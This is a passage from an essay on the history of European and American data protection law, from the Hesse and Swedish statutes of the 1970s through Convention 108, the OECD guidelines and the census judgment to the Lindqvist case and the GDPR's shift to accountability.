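| Hesse, 1970 | A public body stores it on a computer or prepares it for one | Public bodies keep unauthorised people out and correct errors | Commissioner elected by parliament, with no power to give orders |
| Sweden, 1973 | A public or private keeper holds personal data in a computer register | Keepers obtain a permit first, and another to send data abroad | Data Inspection Board, with appeal to the government |
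| United States, 1974 | A federal agency retrieves it by a person's name or number | Agencies announce their systems, limit disclosure and allow access and amendment | No special authority; people can sue |
| West Germany, 1977 | A federal office or company keeps personal data in a sortable file, on any medium | Keepers need a legal basis or consent; larger ones in the private sector appoint an officer | Federal commissioner for federal offices, state authorities for companies |
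| France, 1978 | An organisation processes data about named people by computer; some rules also cover manual files | Public bodies seek an opinion, most private ones file a declaration | CNIL |

Only Hesse and Sweden restricted their laws to computerized records. The American definition does not depend on the use of a computer, and the other two laws covered some paper records but focused on computerized ones. The statutes' choice of records therefore does not support the claim that the technology determined their scope.

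West Germany's definition of a sortable file roughly describes a database, which gives the strong form of the claim some support. On this reading, the law covered paper only where paper worked like a computer, which explains why it left out dossiers. But this changes the claim, because it makes the test how easily an organisation can search and rearrange its records, which it could also do, more slowly, with index cards. The reading also does not help with the American law, since a folder filed under a surname need not be sortable in any other way.

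The lawmakers' reasons are mixed. The 1972 Hesse report quotes the law professor Spiros Simitis, who argued that existing safeguards suited a quite different way of handling information, and that new rules had to fit the specific properties of electronic processing. A Swedish government inquiry, *Integritet offentlighet informationsteknik*, describes the Data Act's purpose as protecting people from undue intrusion caused by registering their data by computer. A lawmaker's reasons probably won't come much closer to the strong form than these do.

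The Danish committee was more pragmatic. It thought that computers had first made the need for a data law apparent, but it acknowledged that some manual registers were large enough to invite the same abuses. It still recommended starting with computers, partly because they gave the law a clear boundary and another sensible one would be hard to find. Legislators could add other records later as the need arose. A law that covered only computerised records may therefore reflect lawmakers' need for a workable definition rather than a belief that only computers posed a danger.

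The committee also sorted the possible rules by purpose. It regarded ordinary duties of secrecy as known legal principles applied to new technology. It thought the real protection came from rules that stop offices from hoarding data, passing them on or linking them in integrated data banks. Those rules address practices that computers had made easy, and a Swedish permit could include them. Most of the duties in the table, like the HEW committee's principles, would suit a paper archive equally well.

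The right to see one's own data is especially hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim, that computers dictated the content of the laws. If they had, one would expect the laws most closely tied to machines to do more to establish this right. Hesse's statute was the most closely tied to machines, but it created no such right and only left existing ones in place. The American law, the least tied to machines, gave people both access to their data and a procedure for disputing what they found.

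West Germany's states took different approaches to data protection, although they had similar computers, the same federal constitution and largely the same legal traditions. By March 1972 only Hesse had a data protection law in force. Bavaria had put a few secrecy rules into its law on organising data processing. Lower Saxony relied on an internal decree, and Bremen and the Saarland had no rules and planned none. A draft law in North Rhine-Westphalia would have covered conventional as well as machine processing and given people a right of access. Drafts there and in Rhineland-Palatinate assigned supervision to committees that included members of parliament, rather than to a single commissioner.

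The technology also did not determine how independent a supervisor should be. On the Danish committee, five members wanted people to be able to appeal the supervisor's decisions to a minister, and five wanted no such appeal. González Fuster (2014) notes in *Privacy and the Protection of Personal Data Avant la Lettre* that even the names of the Hesse, Swedish and French laws differed, and that their purposes were rather unclear.

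The comparison supports the weak form. In Hesse, the government presented its bill as a precaution against the harmful effects of its own computer programme, six months after parliament had approved the computing centres. In France, a plan to link files by computer led directly to a law. The statutes' requirements depended largely on where they were written. Sweden had open archives, there was concern in Hesse about its parliament, and Congress preferred lawsuits to a regulator.

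### Ten thousand applications waiting

The Swedish permit system had considerable advantages in 1973. Hesse's commissioner had warned that once an administration has paid for its machines and reorganised its work around them, changing the system becomes very expensive and sometimes impossible. Requiring a permit let the supervisor catch problems before the money was spent. It also suited a legislature that did not yet know the field well. *Delbetaenkning om offentlige registre* observes that the new laws relied mostly on broad standards and left the details to the supervisor. The committee accepted the risk to legal certainty, because courts can do little to review decisions made under vague rules, but the alternative was to wait until somebody understood every problem.

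By the end of June 1975, after one year, the Board had received about 14,600 cases. Only 15 of its 25 full-time staff handled cases, so each had nearly a thousand. The Board had dealt with about 4,000 applications, and some 10,000 were waiting.

The Board estimated that 90% of the registers, mainly lists of staff, wages and customers, raised no particular privacy problem. It introduced a shorter form for seven common types, including registers of subscribers, tenants and members of associations, and granted permission by stamping the form. Even so, 8,000 to 9,000 of the waiting applications were routine. The other 1,000 to 2,000 probably included most of the difficult cases, since the Board estimated that there were about 1,400 larger and more complicated systems in all.

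Part of this problem was temporary. Swedish organisations had been putting personal data on computers for over ten years, and all of those registers needed permits at once. Only about 840 new applications arrived in the first half of 1975. If the Board had kept up its pace and applications had kept arriving at that rate, it would have cleared the backlog in just over four years. The Board also carried out 272 inspections in its first year. None led to a formal reprimand, which could mean that keepers were obeying the law or that the inspections were not very thorough.

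The law was also costly for record keepers. In the first year, Sweden's statistics office spent about 4 million kronor answering some 30,000 people who asked to see their data, more than the Board's annual budget of 3.4 million. The office objected that people gain little from checking data used only for statistics and never to make decisions about them.

The Board conceded that requiring keepers to notify it would have been enough for nine registers in ten, but it still preferred permits because they gave it a better idea of what was going on. The Danish committee looked at the same figures and unanimously chose notification for Denmark. It reasoned that permits were the most burdensome system to run, and that the choice depended on how much harm a register could do before a supervisor stepped in.

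Von Brunken (1979), in *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden*, reports that the need to amend the Data Act had become obvious and that parliament had seen several bills. *The Data Act 1973*, the Board's English translation of the law as amended to January 1989, shows how far the permit requirement had narrowed by then. Every keeper needed a licence, but needed the Board's permission only for registers that held sensitive data or personal assessments, covered people with no tie to the keeper such as employment or membership, or took data from other files without a legal basis or the person's agreement. Files for purely personal use were exempt. Keepers had to maintain a list of their registers and show it to the Board on request. They no longer needed permission to send data to countries that had joined Convention 108.

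Permits were still required for the kinds of register that had caused alarm in the 1960s, above all dossiers on strangers and links between files. The change also moved much of the paperwork from the Board to the register keepers, much as West Germany had done in 1977 by requiring companies to appoint their own data protection officers.

The law's first clear limit was its reliance on approving each system in advance. This works if systems are few, large and easy to find, because a supervisor can then learn how each one works and an operator cannot hide it. Around 1970 that description fit the government data banks people feared reasonably well, but it already fit the payroll lists that filled the Board's shelves poorly. The fit got steadily worse as computers got cheaper. A small firm could set up a register in an afternoon and alter it the next day, while the Swedish form was designed for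 a system that stayed the same until its keeper applied to change it.

Replacing permits with notification reduces the work per system but still requires the supervisor to keep track of every system. Lloyd (1988), in *Data Processing and Individual Freedom*, made this objection to Britain's Data Protection Act of 1984, which required nearly all computer users who held personal data to register. Lloyd argued that in the age of the personal computer, registration was no realistic check on what users did and mainly used up the supervisor's resources. Lloyd objected to registration but still saw value in having a supervisor.

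Sweden's experience is therefore a reason not to copy the universal permit when regulating AI, but it does not count against the principles the permit was supposed to enforce. The Swedish Act still included purpose limits, correction and free access in 1989. In December 1997 the Swedish government proposed a new law, *Personuppgiftslag* (1997), to replace it. The bill followed an EU directive and covered all automated processing of personal data, as well as manual registers, which the 1973 Act had left out.

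## 1980 to 1994: Automated processing becomes the subject of a treaty and a constitutional right

The statutes of the 1970s were national, but companies were increasingly having data processed abroad. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, had been working towards common rules since 1968, when its Parliamentary Assembly asked in Recommendation 509 whether the European Convention on Human Rights and national law protected privacy well enough against modern science and technology. A study for the member governments found that national laws did not, at least for automated data banks. The governments responded with two resolutions listing principles for electronic data banks, one for the private sector in 1973 and one for the public sector in 1974. Each state could decide how to apply the principles.

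The experts who prepared the resolutions wanted a binding agreement to follow. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on Convention 108, they considered two designs. Under the first, each country would forbid any processing of data about residents of another country that the other country's law forbade. A computing centre in Sweden with customers across Europe would then have had to follow a dozen laws. The experts also did not want people's basic rights to depend on where they lived, so they chose the second design, a set of principles common to all parties.

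Drafting began in 1976. The Council opened the treaty for signature on 28 January 1981, and it came into force in October 1985, once the required five states had ratified it. People cannot base a claim directly on the treaty, only on the national laws that apply its principles. The treaty did not originally require states to have a data protection authority. The drafters left the word "European" out of the title because they hoped countries outside Europe would join.

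### A definition with the computer in it

Convention 108 and its explanatory report both tie data protection to automatic processing, and Article 1 of the Convention singles out privacy among the rights at stake. The report justifies such rules by the increasing use of computers in administration. Payrolls, social security records and medical files were already on computers, and the drafters expected cheaper processing and better telecommunications to lead to more such files. They wrote that "information power" brings a social responsibility, so those who benefit from computerised files must not let the people recorded in them end up in a weaker position.

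The drafters also called the convention "a new type of law", created to deal with the problems of automatic data processing. This official statement directly supports the historical claim, but it only explains why they wanted a treaty. They took most of the content from elsewhere, starting from the two resolutions and adding points from later national laws. They acknowledged that existing rules on privacy, civil wrongs and secrecy already addressed part of the problem, but found that these lacked general rules on storing and using personal information and a way for people to exercise control over what others held about them.

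The treaty defines "automatic processing" in deliberately general terms. The definition names no type of machine and applies even if a machine does only part of the work. The drafters had already seen one term go out of date. The resolutions of 1973 and 1974 referred to an "electronic data bank", but by 1981 this had come to mean a pool of data open to several users. The treaty instead uses "automated data file", which also covers data stored in different places until computers bring them together.

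Other parts of the treaty were narrower. Collecting data did not generally count as processing, although the rules on fair collection and on sending data abroad did apply to it. More importantly, an "identifiable" person meant someone whom others could easily identify. The explanatory report excludes identification "by means of very sophisticated methods". If a hospital removed the names from a file, and only a specialist with a purpose-built program could work out who the patients were, the file would probably have fallen outside the treaty on the drafters' reading. This exclusion may have seemed sensible in 1981, when such work was rare and expensive, but it made the treaty's reach depend on what counted as sophisticated at any given time.

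### The OECD drops the computer

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its own guidelines four months before the treaty opened for signature. Its members were mostly rich countries, including the United States, Japan and Australia as well as much of Western Europe. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) contains eight non-binding principles: collection limits, data quality, stated purposes, use limits, security, openness, individual participation and accountability. The OECD's experts worked closely with the Council of Europe's to avoid needless differences, and most of the principles resemble those in the treaty.

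The two groups disagreed about computers, however. The OECD guidelines apply to personal data that endanger privacy and individual liberties because of their nature, their context or the way they are processed, whether or not the processing is automated. The expert group, led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, considered restricting the guidelines to automatic processing and decided against it. It described the argument that automation was the main cause for concern as "doubtful and, indeed, contested".

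The OECD group's reasons for not limiting its guidelines to computers were partly practical. Many systems mixed manual and automatic steps, and data on paper or microfilm might later end up in a computer. A record keeper could also escape a law on computers by doing the objectionable part by hand. Above all, the experts thought their principles were valid for any technology. A few years earlier, the Danish committee had recommended starting with computers partly because they gave the law a clear boundary, but the OECD group could not find such a boundary. It did allow member countries to apply the guidelines only to automatic processing.

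This comparison is difficult to reconcile with the strong form of the historical claim, that the technology determined the law. The two groups worked in the same years, knew the same machines and were in regular contact, yet only one made automation the default condition for protection. The American Privacy Act already covered paper records, which may have influenced the OECD's choice, but that would be another case in which a country's legal habits shaped the rules more than the technology did.

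The OECD experts also discussed whether people should have a right to reasons for any adverse decision based on their data. They were sympathetic but thought the right too broad for a set of privacy rules. Under the guidelines, if the welfare office had refused to show the woman whose housing benefit was cut its data on her, she could have demanded reasons for the refusal but not for the cut itself.

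### Trade and data havens

Both texts also had an economic purpose, which raises a third objection to the historical claim. Governments may have adopted these rules more to keep data moving between countries than to address a threat from computers.

The OECD asked its members to avoid creating "unjustified obstacles" to data flows in the name of privacy, and its earlier work referred to protecting "data trade" through fair competition. In April 1985 its ministers adopted a further declaration on data flows connected with trade, computerised information services and exchanges within multinational companies (reprinted alongside the guidelines in OECD, 2001). The Council of Europe's drafters had instructions to prepare a treaty on data processing abroad and across borders. Meanwhile, the European Commission was studying whether differences between national laws distorted competition, and it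 waited for the treaty before deciding what to do itself.

If all parties to the treaty follow the same basic principles, none has much reason to stop data from going to another. Under Article 12, therefore, a party may not forbid such transfers, or require special permission for them, solely to protect privacy. There are two exceptions. A party may restrict transfers of data to which it gives special protection, unless the other party's protection is equivalent. It may also restrict transfers that pass through another party's territory to a country outside the treaty in order to get around its law.

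The second exception targeted "data havens", countries with weak data protection laws or none, to which a company might move its processing. Sweden's export permits were one defence against them. The drafters thought such controls were understandable but endangered the free flow of information. Under the treaty, a state could keep its permit system, but it had to approve transfers to other parties unless an exception applied.

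The worry about data havens and the wish for free flow are different motives, although the objection tends to combine them. Somebody who wants to stop a company from sending its payroll to a data haven is trying to protect the employees. Free flow matters more to business, but the Council of Europe also based it on freedom of expression, which includes receiving information across borders. The official reasons call for some caution, since the OECD experts admitted that privacy interests could be hard to tell apart from interests in trade, culture and national sovereignty. The Council of Europe's drafters insisted that only balancing individual rights and interests could justify the treaty's restrictions on processing, and they warned against using the treaty to put up trade barriers, which suggests that some people suspected other motives.

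The order of events is stronger evidence against the objection. Hesse's law of 1970 covered only computing in its own public sector. Recommendation 509 concerned privacy and technology, and the two resolutions dealt with data banks, not exports. A data haven can exist only once another country has a law worth escaping. Trade therefore cannot explain the first laws, but it helps explain why countries that had them wanted their neighbours to have similar ones, and it gave countries without a law a reason to pass one.

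Trade and automation were also connected, because computers and telecommunications had made it practical to use a database in another country, and banks, airlines and credit card companies were already doing so. The weak form of the historical claim still holds, but it explains the national laws better than the international texts, because trade did much to turn laws prompted by computers into a common standard.

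### The census judgment

West Germany's census case arose from the government's plan to count the population in the spring of 1983, for the first time since 1970. Under the Census Act, people could be fined for not answering questions about their religion, main source of income, education, job, journey to work, heating and rent. Municipalities could then compare some of the answers with the local population registers and correct the registers.

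Parliament had passed the Act unanimously, according to *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development* (Rouvroy and Poullet, 2009). But citizens' groups called for a boycott and some opponents went to the Federal Constitutional Court, as the Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge* recounts. The court put the census on hold in April and gave its judgment in December.

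The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) builds on a right from the court's earlier cases. The West German constitution protects human dignity and the free development of the personality, and the court had inferred from this that people may, in principle, decide for themselves how much of their personal lives to reveal.

The judges then noted that officials making a decision about someone once had to put the files together by hand, whereas computers let them keep the details indefinitely and retrieve them within seconds from any distance. Officials could also combine these details with data from other collections into a partial or almost complete profile, and the person would have no adequate way to check whether it was accurate or how others used it.

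The judges then argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to make their own plans and decisions. Somebody who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may decide not to go. The judges considered this harmful to democracy as well as to the individual, because a democracy needs citizens who take part. They inferred this from how people would probably act, not from evidence that anybody had stayed at home.

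From these premises they derived a right to "informational self-determination", the authority of individuals to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their personal data. The right could not be limited to intimate facts, because how much a piece of information matters depends on its purpose and what it can be linked to. With automatic processing, it could "no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant". In the benefit claim, for example, the former partner's old address mattered little until a program linked it to the woman's claim and cut her award.

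Convention 108 lists categories of data that need special safeguards, including data on health, religion and political opinions, although its drafters agreed that the risk usually depends on context. The OECD experts could not agree on any such list. The court's reasoning is harder to reconcile with the view of the convention's drafters that identification by sophisticated methods does not count, since linking records is how somebody might put a name to an apparently anonymous one. The court objected to a clause allowing statistical offices to pass on census records without names, partly because officials could easily work out whose records they were.

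The right does not give anyone absolute control over their data, the court said, because information about a person also reflects that person's dealings with others. This is quite far from Westin's proposal to treat personal information as property. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but only through a clear and proportionate law with safeguards against abuse.

The safeguards needed depend on how the state will use the data. If officials want data about identifiable people to administer taxes or benefits, for instance, the law must specify the purpose precisely, and they may collect only what that purpose requires. They may not stockpile data for purposes yet to be decided. The law must also protect the data against other uses, including when one agency asks another for help. The state must tell people about the processing and eventually delete the data. The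 court also considered independent data protection officers essential, because citizens can see so little of what happens inside a computer system.

Statistics cannot work under such strict purpose limitation, because planners do not know in advance every question they will want to answer. The court therefore instead required statistical offices to keep the answers confidential, store names and other identifying details separately, and delete those details as soon as possible. These protections also made practical sense, because people who do not trust a census are less likely to answer it truthfully.

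On this basis, the court upheld the questions but struck down three clauses on sharing the answers. The clearest problem was the clause that let officials use the answers to correct the population registers. Registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so an answer given for statistics could reach almost any authority. The Act forbade officials to use the information against the person who had supplied it, but the court found this insufficient. It upheld a clause on scientific research because researchers would not receive names or addresses. It also required parliament to add safeguards, such as telling people their rights in writing and not sending census-takers to work near their own homes.

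Parliament passed a revised Census Act in 1985, and the census took place in 1987. Yang and Yan contrast banning the use of data with setting conditions for it. They cite the case as evidence, and the outcome supports them. Although the court described a right to decide for oneself, answering the census remained compulsory. The duties on the officials who held the answers were people's main protection.

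The judgment is better evidence for the historical claim than the treaty is. The judges argued that because computers made data easy to link, there had to be strict limits on the purposes it was used for and on how it was shared. Their reasoning is some of the best support for the strong form of the claim. But the underlying right was older, and the court had already warned against registering and cataloguing people's personalities in a case about a sample census.

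### A law built around files

The judges in the census case were mainly worried about large integrated systems run by the state. By the time the census took place, small computers and networks were spreading quickly, and some of the best-informed supporters of data protection law thought it was already becoming outdated.

One of them was Spiros Simitis, who was also Hesse's data protection commissioner. In *Reviewing Privacy In an Information Society* (1987), he argued that modern data collection had changed the privacy debate. In a passage that appears in Dorsen's casebook *Dignity, Privacy, and Personal Autonomy* (2010), he observed that privacy disputes no longer arose from particular individuals' problems but affected everyone. Smart cards and videotex, an early system for viewing information on a screen at home, could record people's daily activities in great detail. Simitis therefore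 wanted legislators to keep revising data protection rules as the technology changed.

*New technologies* (1989), by the Council of Europe's own experts, describes the legislators of the 1970s as having tried "to freeze technology within a legal framework". They had in mind a mainframe computer that held a file, with a controller whom a supervisor could always find. But while they were finishing their laws, computers became cheaper and far more numerous, and engineers connected them by telephone lines.

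The study examined three services that did not fit this picture well. One was telemetry, the automatic collection of data from a distance, as in West Germany's Temex system for reading electricity meters. The householder fills in no form and may not know when a reading takes place. Legislators could deal with such cases one at a time. The West German post office, which ran the network, had to send readings to the electricity company within four days and then erase its copy. Hesse required people's consent before anyone monitored their homes or workplaces remotely.

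The others were interactive media, such as France's Minitel terminals, and electronic mail. Minitel's paid services took in 360 million francs in the first half of 1986, compared with 260 million in the whole of 1985. With electronic mail, it was hard to identify the controller. The sender writes the message, a central computer stores it and the recipient decides when to read it, so nobody clearly makes all the decisions that a controller makes under the law.

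The study's experts were unsure how to fit some services, such as teleconferencing, into its three categories. They found it more useful to sort services as a Dutch professor, Arnbak, had proposed, by who controls the timing and subject of a transfer and whether the information comes from an individual or a central source. Data protection problems arise when the information comes from individuals, whatever the device. The case for supervision is stronger if an institution also decides when to collect it, as with the electricity meter. Arnbak thought that laws tied to a particular technology, including press and television law, would probably become outdated.

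The Council of Europe responded mostly by adding detail outside the treaty, and did not modernise the treaty's text until 2018. In February 1987, Privacy Laws & Business (1987) reported that a working party was preparing a recommendation on employees' data. The working party was examining audio-visual monitoring, telephone logs and genetic screening, which the nuclear industry used to assess a worker's risk of cancer from family history.

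Convention 108's general definition of automatic processing suited later computers better than its concepts of a file and a controller did. It included storing, altering and retrieving data, which home computers do just as mainframes do, so the law reached much further as computers spread. In 1980 the OECD experts had foreseen people using microcomputers for private purposes that were "both harmless and impossible to control". A student who kept friends' addresses on a home computer was processing data automatically as the treaty defined it, and the treaty applied to those files unless the student's country had excluded them.

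## 1995 to 2026: From computer files to nearly all use of personal data

People had demanded data protection laws because of government data banks, yet the laws also covered a student who kept friends' addresses on a home computer. The EU's *Data Protection Directive* of 1995 exempted such cases, along with anything else a private person does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", but it widened the law in most other respects. Its test was whether somebody had done anything with personal data, rather than whether they kept a file. The GDPR and the Council of Europe's modernised treaty of 2018 both adopted the same test.

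### How the file lost its place

The European Parliament had been asking for common data protection rules since 1975. For years the Commission left the subject to the Council of Europe, and in 1981 it only recommended that member states ratify Convention 108. The Commission changed course as the single market approached. Several member states still had no data protection law, and countries that had one could hold up transfers of personal data to them. In 1989 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, let Fiat's French subsidiary send employee records to Turin only after the Italian parent company signed a contract to protect them.

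In July 1990 the Commission proposed a directive, a type of law that sets a result member states must achieve through their own national laws. The first draft still applied to files and had separate rules for public and private bodies. After Parliament's first reading, the Commission dropped both in an amended draft of October 1992. The final text applied to "processing", which it defined about as broadly as the GDPR does now.

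A supervisor applying a law about files first has to find a collection of records with a keeper and a purpose, whereas a law about processing can apply to a single operation. An employee who types a customer's name into an email has processed personal data, even if the email never becomes part of any collection. The directive kept the file as a test only for paper records, which it covered if they belonged to a structured filing system. Like the OECD's experts, the legislators wanted to stop organisations from escaping the law by doing the work by hand. Member states could, however, give organisations until October 2007 to bring existing manual files into line with the main rules.

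### Four texts compared

Because the directive worked through national laws, its effects varied. According to Silicon Republic's *GDPR and the evolution of data protection* (2018), Ireland did not put it into domestic law until 2003, five years after the deadline. The Commission chose to replace the directive with a directly binding regulation. A public consultation in 2009 drew 168 responses, and the Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. Parliament backed it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions, and reached agreement with the Commission and the member states' governments at the end of 2015.

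The Council of Europe was revising its own treaty over the same years. According to the explanatory report to its *Convention 108+* (2018), the drafters took "utmost care" to keep the two texts consistent. A comparison with the older instruments shows that they largely succeeded.

| | Convention 108 (1981) | Directive (1995) | GDPR (2016) | Convention 108+ (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the law | Automated files and automatic processing; paper if a state chooses | Any operation by computer; paper in a structured filing system | As in the directive | As in the directive |
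| Who carries the burden | States must legislate; people must ask what a file contains | Controllers notify an authority | Controllers must be able to prove that they comply; processors have duties too | As in the GDPR, in less detail |
| Control before or after | Each state decides | Mostly before: notification, and prior checks of risky plans | Controllers assess risky plans before they start; authorities mostly step in afterwards | Controllers examine the likely impact before they start; authorities mostly step in afterwards |
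| Sanctions | Each state sets its own | Each state sets its own | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Each state sets its own; authorities must be able to rule on violations |
| Reach beyond the border | Data move freely between parties, with two exceptions | Covers outsiders who use equipment in the EU; exports need adequate protection | Covers outsiders who sell to people in the EU or monitor them; exports need adequate protection or other safeguards | Covers whatever falls under a party's jurisdiction; exports to non-parties need appropriate protection |

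The scope of data protection law changed most with the 1995 directive, while enforcement changed most with the GDPR. Nearly all of the GDPR's definitions were familiar from the directive, but most of its procedures were new.

The EU needed two attempts to extend its data protection law to foreign companies. In 1995 the legislators were thinking of a foreign company that ran a computing centre or a terminal in Europe, so they applied the law to foreign companies that used "equipment" there. Then websites began to place cookies, small identifying files, on visitors' computers. In 2002 the EU's data protection authorities took the view that a visitor's own computer could be the foreign company's equipment, because the company used it to store and collect data. This brought American websites under European law, but it stretched the meaning of "equipment". The GDPR instead applies to foreign companies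 that serve or monitor people in the EU. The drafters of Convention 108+ chose an even more general term, "jurisdiction", and explained that they wanted it to stand the test of time.

### A web page in a Swedish parish

In late 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who taught confirmation classes in the Swedish parish of Alseda, took a computer course and built some web pages at home to help young parishioners prepare for confirmation. The pages also described Lindqvist and 18 colleagues in the parish, with mild humour, and gave some of their names, telephone numbers, jobs and hobbies. Lindqvist wrote that one colleague had injured a foot and was working half-time.

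Lindqvist had not asked her colleagues' permission, and she took the pages down when she learned that some of them minded. But Sweden had just replaced its permit system with a law implementing the directive. A prosecutor charged her with processing personal data without notifying the Data Inspection Board, processing sensitive data without authorisation, and transferring data to other countries. A court fined her 4,000 kronor. She appealed, and the appeal court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive meant.

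The case had almost nothing in common with the dangers of 1970, since no organisation was behind the pages, no files were linked and nobody made a decision about anyone. Lindqvist argued that merely mentioning a person on a web page was not automatic processing. She conceded that it might be if she had put the names into hidden keywords for search engines to index. This was a sensible distinction, and quite close to West Germany's 1977 definition, which depended on whether records could be sorted and re-sorted.

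In November 2003, the court rejected the argument. Putting a page on the internet means loading it onto a server, and computers do at least part of that work, so the directive applied. The household exemption did not apply, because it covered only private and family life, and she had made the data available to an indefinite number of people. The remark about the foot was health data, one of the directive's most sensitive categories. Advocate General Tizzano, the court's legal adviser in the case, had argued that the directive was a single-market measure and so did not cover a parish page with no economic purpose. The court disagreed, partly because a test of economic connection would have made the directive's limits unpredictable.

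The court read the rules on exports more narrowly. It held that a person in a member state who loaded a page onto a host established in the EU was not transferring data abroad, even though anyone in the world could open the page, as they could Lindqvist's pages about her colleagues. The judges pointed out that the directive's chapter on exports did not mention the internet, and that legislators in the early 1990s could hardly have had web pages in mind. They also reasoned that if every upload counted as an export, a single country with poor protection would oblige member states to keep all personal data off the web.

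The court applied the definition of processing to a technology its drafters had barely heard of, but refused to apply the rule on data exports to it. Both results are defensible, though neither follows from the wording alone. The judges relied on the text for the first and on the consequences of applying it for the second. They left the Swedish courts to balance her colleagues' privacy against her freedom of expression, considering how long the breach had lasted and how much the protection mattered to the people concerned.

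Sweden's legislators were unhappy with a law that treated an online parish newsletter much like a credit register. From 2007 they exempted ordinary running text, including most web pages and emails, from most of the rules, as long as the use did not violate anyone's personal integrity. In effect, they returned to the earlier test of whether data were structured. The GDPR did not allow this exemption, and Sweden ended it in 2018.

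The Council of Europe adopted the Lindqvist rule in the explanatory report to its new treaty. The household exemption covers sharing pictures within a family or a restricted circle of friends, but not on a public website. It also does not cover a home security camera that films part of the street, following another ruling of the EU court. The report does not settle how the exemption applies to larger closed groups. The organiser of a closed online group of 400 neighbours, for example, would have to guess whether it is covered.

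### Wording that names no machine

The Lindqvist case shows how technology-neutral rules work and why they cause trouble. The phrase "any operation performed on personal data" covers a punched card in 1965, a parish web page in 1998 and a voice assistant in 2018 without amendment. The Council of Europe's drafters agreed early on that the treaty's general and neutral character "must be maintained".

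Some neutral rules contain a standard whose effect changes as technology develops. Identifiability is the clearest example. The 2018 report replaces the 1981 exclusion based on "very sophisticated methods" with one for people whom others could identify only with unreasonable time, effort or resources, and adds that technological developments may change what is unreasonable. Suppose a hospital removes the names from its patient files. If identifying the patients would take a specialist several months, the files are probably anonymous and the treaty does not apply. If anyone can buy a program five years later that identifies them in an afternoon, the unchanged files become personal data.

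This lets the rule keep up with new methods, but the hospital can never settle the question for good. The 2018 report calls for regular re-evaluation of the technical safeguards against identification. A large hospital with a legal department may manage that, but a small charity will not if it has published its anonymised survey results and forgotten about them.

The report also extends identification beyond names. A person is identifiable if somebody can single them out and treat them differently, for example through a phone, an internet address or a gaming device. An advertising company that recognises a phone can connect records without knowing its owner's name, much as officials could have done with a universal identity number. Because the existing law was worded neutrally, the authorities could apply it to this practice without a new law.

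The drawback is that the law's application remains uncertain until a court rules. The directive covered Lindqvist's pages from the day she published them, but nobody could be sure of this for five years. Search engines had been indexing people's names since the mid-1990s without a settled answer on whether their operators had the duties of a controller. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that a search engine's operator is a controller for the personal data in its results, in a case that began when a Spaniard objected to links to old newspaper notices about his debts.

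Neutral drafting therefore moves much of the delay between a technology and the law from the legislature to the courts. This is often an improvement, because a court can answer one question without reopening the whole statute, and people have at least an arguable right in the meantime. But courts answer only the questions brought to them, and they do so after the fact, when a company may have built its business on the opposite assumption or a volunteer may already have a criminal conviction.

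A legislature that named each technology would give clearer instructions, but the history of the terms "electronic data bank" and "equipment" suggests that they would not stay clear for long. The Council of Europe achieves some clarity and some durability by putting general rules in the treaty and detail in recommendations. However, the recommendations are not binding, so the certainty they offer depends on whether authorities and courts are willing to follow them.

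### From notification to accountability

Registering each file cannot work when the legal test covers every operation on a computer. The directive nevertheless kept a form of registration. Controllers had to notify the authority before they began automated processing, and the authority entered the details in a public register. States could simplify the procedure or grant exemptions for low-risk processing. They could also exempt organisations that appointed an independent data protection official, which was the German approach.

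Ireland's figures suggest that such registers covered only a small share of the organisations using personal data. Its 1988 law required certain categories of organisation to register, and the register grew from 1,194 entries in 1989 to just over 7,000 by early 2018, according to Silicon Republic. Over the same period, computers spread to practically every business in the country. The EU eventually came to share Lloyd's low opinion of registration. The GDPR's preamble acknowledges that general notification was costly and did not always improve protection, and the Commission put the cost to business at €130 million a year.

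The GDPR replaced notification with accountability, the duty to comply with its principles and be able to demonstrate compliance. The earlier example of the welfare office handling a benefit claim can show how the regulation's main parts fit together.

Before linking its program to the tax authority and the population register, the office would very probably need an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when processing is likely to put people at high risk. Officials would have to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, identify the dangers to claimants and choose measures against them. If they did this properly, they would notice that people often move without telling the register. If the office could not reduce a high risk, it would have to consult the data protection authority, which has eight weeks to advise, or up to 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the processing.

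Data protection by design means building the safeguards into the system. The program could flag a second adult at the address and wait for the claimant's reply, so that an old entry alone does not cut her award. Data protection by default means that a system's standard settings should use no more data than necessary. The explanatory report on Convention 108+ gives the example of a social network, which should by default show a post to a chosen circle and not to the whole internet.

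The office must also record the purposes of its processing, the kinds of data and the recipients, and show this record to the authority on request. The record closely resembles the list that Swedish keepers had to maintain by 1989. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, but not for regular processing, so few of them benefit.

The office must notify the authority within 72 hours of discovering a data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the office must also tell the people affected. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package to amend the EU's digital laws, proposed a longer deadline for notifying the authority. Convention 108+ sets no number of hours and requires notice only of breaches that may seriously interfere with people's rights.

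Checks before processing begins have survived, but controllers now carry out most of them. Sweden's Board once ruled on every application. Under the GDPR, the authority sees only the cases that controllers bring to it, that people complain about, or that it finds by inspection. The word "risk" appears 76 times in the GDPR, compared with eight times in the directive. When risk determines what a controller must do, the controller nearly always makes the first estimate of that risk.

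Self-assessment is the weak point of the design, because a company about to launch a product has every reason to conclude that the risk is acceptable, and it writes the document on which others will judge it. The reform can be read as an honest response to a field too large to license, or as a way to relieve business of a burden and present this as an improvement. The Commission offered both reasons, and they are compatible. A self-assessment does at least force an organisation to write down its reasoning, which an authority can later hold against it, whereas a notification form from 1998 recorded what the organisation did but hardly ever whether it was justified in doing so.

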